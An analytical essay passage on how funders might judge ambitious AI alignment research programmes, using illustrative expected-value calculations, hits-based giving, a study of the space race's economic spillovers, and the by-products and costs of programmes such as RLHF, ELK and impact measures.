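If a funder makes ten grants, each with a 10% chance of success, the probability that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. So a funder who chose well could easily end up with nothing, and a careless one could get lucky. To judge the decisions, an outsider has to know how likely success seemed beforehand and whether that estimate was reasonable.

Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, often write down probabilities when they investigate a grant, so their predictions can later be checked against what happened. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the example of being 70% confident that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. If the staff judge well, about 70% of the predictions they make with that confidence should come true. But Open Philanthropy warns that the person who made a prediction usually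 scores it too, and that the scored predictions may not be representative.

Reviews by outsiders mostly measure results. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) investigated what had become of early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a small funder, using public information and without contacting the people involved. This method can find a published paper, but it can't show how likely the paper seemed when the fund made the grant. The fund does publish its reasons, but according to its *August 2019* (2019), the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the case for it, so readers may not learn what the other managers doubted.

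### A calculation with invented numbers

The expected value of a programme is roughly

*V* = *pS* + *B* − *H* − *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the programme reaches its aim, and *S* is what success would be worth. *B* is the expected worth of its by-products, counting only the share the programme deserves credit for. *H* is the expected harm, counted the same way, and *C* is the cost.

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a programme costs $10 million and has a 1% chance of solving a problem whose solution would be worth $2 billion. Then *pS* is $20 million. The programme also has a 40% chance of producing a technique that does $100 million of good and $20 million of harm. Other people would probably have developed the technique a little later, so the programme gets 25% of both the credit and the blame. *B* is therefore 0.4 × 0.25 × $100 million, or $10 million, and *H* is $2 million.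 The total is 20 + 10 − 2 − 10 = $18 million.

The funder could instead spend the $10 million developing the technique directly. This might work 80% of the time, but it has no chance of solving the larger problem. Its value is 20 − 4 − 10 = $6 million.

| Assumptions | Ambitious programme | Direct funding |
|---|---:|---:|
| As above | $18 million | $6 million |
| The technique does $80 million of harm | $12 million | −$6 million |
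| The chance of solving the problem is only 0.1% | $0 | $6 million |
| The chance is 0.1%, and direct funding works only 20% of the time | $0 | −$6 million |

With these numbers, the by-product doesn't pay for the programme, which would lose $2 million on average if it had no chance of reaching its aim. The programme beats direct funding only if its chance of success is above 0.4%. The answer therefore depends mostly on the chance of success, which is the input people know least about. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.4% chance from a 0.1% chance.

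The other important input, shown in the last row of the table, is whether anyone could have named the technique in advance. Linear probes and proof assistants already existed, so a funder who wanted better ones could have paid for them directly. Training by debate is different because the idea was part of the programme itself. Sparse autoencoders fall somewhere in between because the interpretability programme applied an old method at a new scale.

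Many funders of alignment research think that failure could be catastrophic for humanity, so they would put *S* far above $2 billion. By-products then hardly affect the total unless they make a solution more likely. A critic that helps people check later alignment research might do this, while one that only makes a coding product more reliable probably wouldn't. A very large *S* also makes almost any programme look worthwhile, however small its chance of success, so it can't help a funder choose between two programmes that are both unlikely to succeed.

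### Hits-based giving

The best-known argument for funding long shots relies on rare successes. In 2016, Open Philanthropy called its approach "hits-based giving" and said it would fund work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. It would rate a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Open Philanthropy has since said that hits-based giving is still central to its grantmaking.

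Open Philanthropy's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. In both cases, the research achieved roughly what the funder had wanted. The examples show that one success can make up for many failures, but they are not evidence about the value of what failed projects leave behind. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that survivorship bias might affect its list, since nobody knows how many failures there were for each success, but said it had not picked the examples from a huge number of philanthropists.

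Open Philanthropy also argued that philanthropists are unusually well placed to support early, unproven work because they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience. This weakens the case for funding ambitious programmes for their by-products. Companies already have good reason to develop a cheap monitor or a better way to train chatbots, so a philanthropist adds most by funding work that companies won't.

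The approach also involves estimating how much damage a project could do if it is misguided. For an alignment programme, that estimate should cover the by-products as well as the main aim. If Habryka is right about RLHF, most of the harm from Christiano's programme came from that technique, even though it worked.

### Productive mistakes

Some alignment researchers argue that research normally advances through failed attempts. They call these attempts "productive mistakes", an idea they take from the mathematician Goro Shimura's description of his friend Yutaka Taniyama. Taniyama and Shimura formulated the conjecture that was later key to Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

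Copernicus's model of the solar system is another example, because at first it predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. Computer science grew out of an abstract debate about the foundations of mathematics. By this standard, ELK has already been useful. People who tried to solve it had to explain exactly why each proposal failed, and the theorem of Friedl and colleagues rules out a class of methods.

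The main objection to justifying ambitious programmes by their by-products is that alignment researchers have one particular problem to solve. An idea that is useful for something else doesn't help them solve it, and a list of famous mistakes doesn't show how often a mistake helps with the problem it was meant for. Copernicus's idea did eventually help astronomers with their original problem, so it is a better precedent than computer science. Many ideas that looked bad at first really were bad, and nobody has found a good way to tell these from promising ones in advance.

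This objection applies more to some by-products than to others. A probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks is useful, but it doesn't bring anyone much closer to solving ELK. Stiennon and colleagues' experiments with deliberately overtrained summarisers are a better example of a productive mistake, because they measured a failure that any later method based on learned rewards has to deal with.

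### Research without a plan

A related argument is that funders shouldn't expect researchers to explain in advance how a discovery will be useful. Newton could hardly have predicted how engineers would use his mechanics. One commenter on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* wrote that big breakthroughs create possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand, and thought that alignment researchers spend too much time working backwards from the result they want and too little looking for questions on which they can get useful feedback.

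This argument fits some programmes better than others. The researchers who studied image networks neuron by neuron did not know what they would find, whereas Safeguarded AI began with a definite product as its goal. Curiosity also does not reliably lead to safe research, because it drove much of the early AI research that created the alignment problem.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo supports one form of the argument, although he believes much alignment research has done harm. He favours research that rewards deep investigation over work that seems useful only at the margin. But he thinks people can easily invent reasons why their own work mattered, because the past might have gone so many ways without them. He compares arguments about small advantages over other people to the reasoning of an investor who admits the market is a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. Both depend on guessing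 how other people will react.

The hypothetical technique from the earlier calculation, which does $100 million of good and $20 million of harm, shows how widely such stories can differ. Someone who gives the programme all the credit and treats the harm as inevitable can claim a net benefit of $100 million. Someone who assigns the programme 25% of both the good and the harm gets $20 million, and a critic who gives it all the blame and no credit gets −$20 million.

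A plan written before the results are known leaves less room to invent a justification afterwards. RLHF meets this standard fairly well. The 2018 debate proposal already relied on its central idea, so a funder at the time could reasonably have counted RLHF as a likely benefit. It would have been much harder to justify shard theory in 2022 by predicting a library of steering vectors for software developers.

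### What the space race did for the economy

Politicians who want an ambitious research programme often cite the wider benefits of the race to the Moon. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) tested this claim and found "only modest economic effects" in the industries most closely connected with space.

The spending was enormous. In 2021 dollars, NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to about $51 billion in 1966, when it made up 4.4% of the federal budget. NASA hired firms that were already good at the relevant technologies. Those firms might have grown quickly anyway, so simply comparing them with other firms would have been misleading. Kantor and Whalley (2023) explain how they dealt with this in an earlier draft of the study:

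1. They used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that a country needed to get into space.
2. They searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialised in those technologies.
3. They compared the growth of these local industries with that of others, before and after the space race began, using data from 1947 to 1992.

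They took the list from the Soviet programme because NASA's own choices might have reflected what American firms happened to do well.

Space industries in these counties grew about 35–50% more, according to *Technological spillovers* (2025), the American Economic Association's interview with both researchers. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. The firms became larger without becoming much more productive. Better technology can take decades to affect productivity, but the effects were not much larger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the 1960s and 1970s.

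Each dollar of spending raised output by about $0.30. Florida State University, where Kantor works, compares this with $0.60 to $0.80 for government spending in general. The figure is uncertain, since it was about $1.60 in the 2023 draft. In both versions, the benefits did not spread to other local firms.

The study could still have missed some benefits. Kantor and Whalley looked only at manufacturing in large urban counties, and in the draft they called their spillover estimates likely lower bounds. The estimates leave out NASA's spending at universities and in its own research centres, and any technology that spread to other countries. The draft also cites contrary evidence from a 2022 study by Helena Schweiger and colleagues, which found that the "Science Cities" the Soviet government created for space and military research are more productive and innovative today.

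The result may not apply directly to alignment. Kantor thinks the space race mainly combined and sped up existing ideas, and that fundamental research may produce more spillovers. Reverse engineering neural networks and the complexity theory behind debate are closer to fundamental research than building a rocket was. Alignment researchers also publish many of their methods, so others can easily copy them. And a technique can be very useful to AI developers without measurably affecting a county's manufacturing.

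The comparison is also less favourable to alignment programmes because no ambitious one has reached its aim. Whalley argues that people should judge a mission like the Moon landing by how much they value completing it. According to the Astronomy website, the two researchers were not trying to decide whether the space race was worth the money, and someone who cared about reaching the Moon could reasonably say that it was. Supporters of an ambitious alignment programme can point only to its partial results and remaining chance of success. The study is a good reason not to assume that large by-products will appear, but it can't be used to estimate their size.

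### Programmes that left little in ordinary use

Looking only at programmes with well-known by-products makes by-products seem more common than they are. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, impact measures and logical induction all addressed central parts of alignment, but none appears to be in regular use at an AI company.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. A person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. They used related reasoning to explain why a robot might let someone switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the person. Acting immediately is worth (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 on average. If the robot waits for permission and the person allows the action only if it is good, the average is (4 +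 0) / 2 = 2. The robot therefore does better by waiting, unless it is sure of the goal or the person makes too many mistakes.

Impact measures are meant to stop an AI from causing side effects that nobody thought to forbid. One version, developed by Alex Turner before his work on shard theory, penalises actions that change how well the AI could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose a robot earns 2 points for fetching a box quickly but breaks a vase on the way. If breaking the vase changes its ability to pursue two other goals by 4 and 2 points, the penalty is the average, 3, and the robot's total is −1. A slower route that earns 1 point and breaks nothing is therefore better. It is hard to choose other goals and a penalty size that prevent serious harm without stopping the AI from doing anything useful.

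Logical induction came from MIRI, also in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats these probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs buy and sell bets, and sets the prices so that no such program can win an unlimited amount while risking only a fixed amount. For example, before calculating a distant digit of π, it should learn to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. The method is far too slow for practical use.

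Ordinary use is a harsh test for logical induction. Ngo explains that people at MIRI had warned against linking its research directly to possible applications. In 2015, Nate Soares said the guiding question was what researchers would still be unable to do even if the problem were much simpler. A funder who wanted clearer thinking may have got it, which adoption levels don't measure.

Together with shard theory and the five larger programmes, these make nine. Three of the nine left a technique that owes a good deal to the programme and that laboratories use at least for routine testing: amplification (RLHF), reverse engineering (sparse autoencoders) and shard theory (steering vectors). One-third is close to the 40% in the invented example, but the true rate is probably lower, because programmes that left nothing behind are the easiest to overlook. The count can also miss indirect benefits.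 For example, Turner's work on impact measures helped to train a researcher who later developed steering vectors, but impact measures get no credit for that in a list of techniques.

The same nine programmes are very weak evidence about the chance of solving alignment. If each had an independent 1% chance, the probability that all nine would fail is 0.99⁹, or about 91%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it is about 99%. Failure was likely either way, so the record can't distinguish between the two estimates. It does count against much higher ones, because if each programme had a 30% chance, the probability that all nine would fail is only about 4%.

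### Published costs

Nobody appears to have published the full cost of most of these programmes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't seem to have said how much they spent on amplification, debate or interpretability, including salaries. The available figures cover very different things:

| Spending | Published amount | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|
| ELK prizes, 2022 | $274,000 | Prizes only, without the cost of ARC's own research |
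| Safeguarded AI, from 2024 | £59 million | The planned programme, including work that ARIA later changed |
| Learning one Atari game from human comparisons, 2017 | About $61 | Computing and paid labelling, without researchers' salaries |
| Long-Term Future Fund, two rounds in 2019 | $1,290,847 | 34 grants, not all for AI alignment |

The last row combines the 21 grants listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), worth $875,150, with the 13 grants from that August, worth $415,697. The average grant was just under $38,000, which might support one person for several months but not a large research team.

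The missing figures make it impossible to say whether RLHF or sparse autoencoders were good value as by-products. They matter less when a funder is choosing between two ways to spend the same amount, because *C* is the same for both. But Safeguarded AI's budget was more than 200 times the total of the ELK prizes, so it needs a much better chance of success, or much more useful by-products, to be equally good value.
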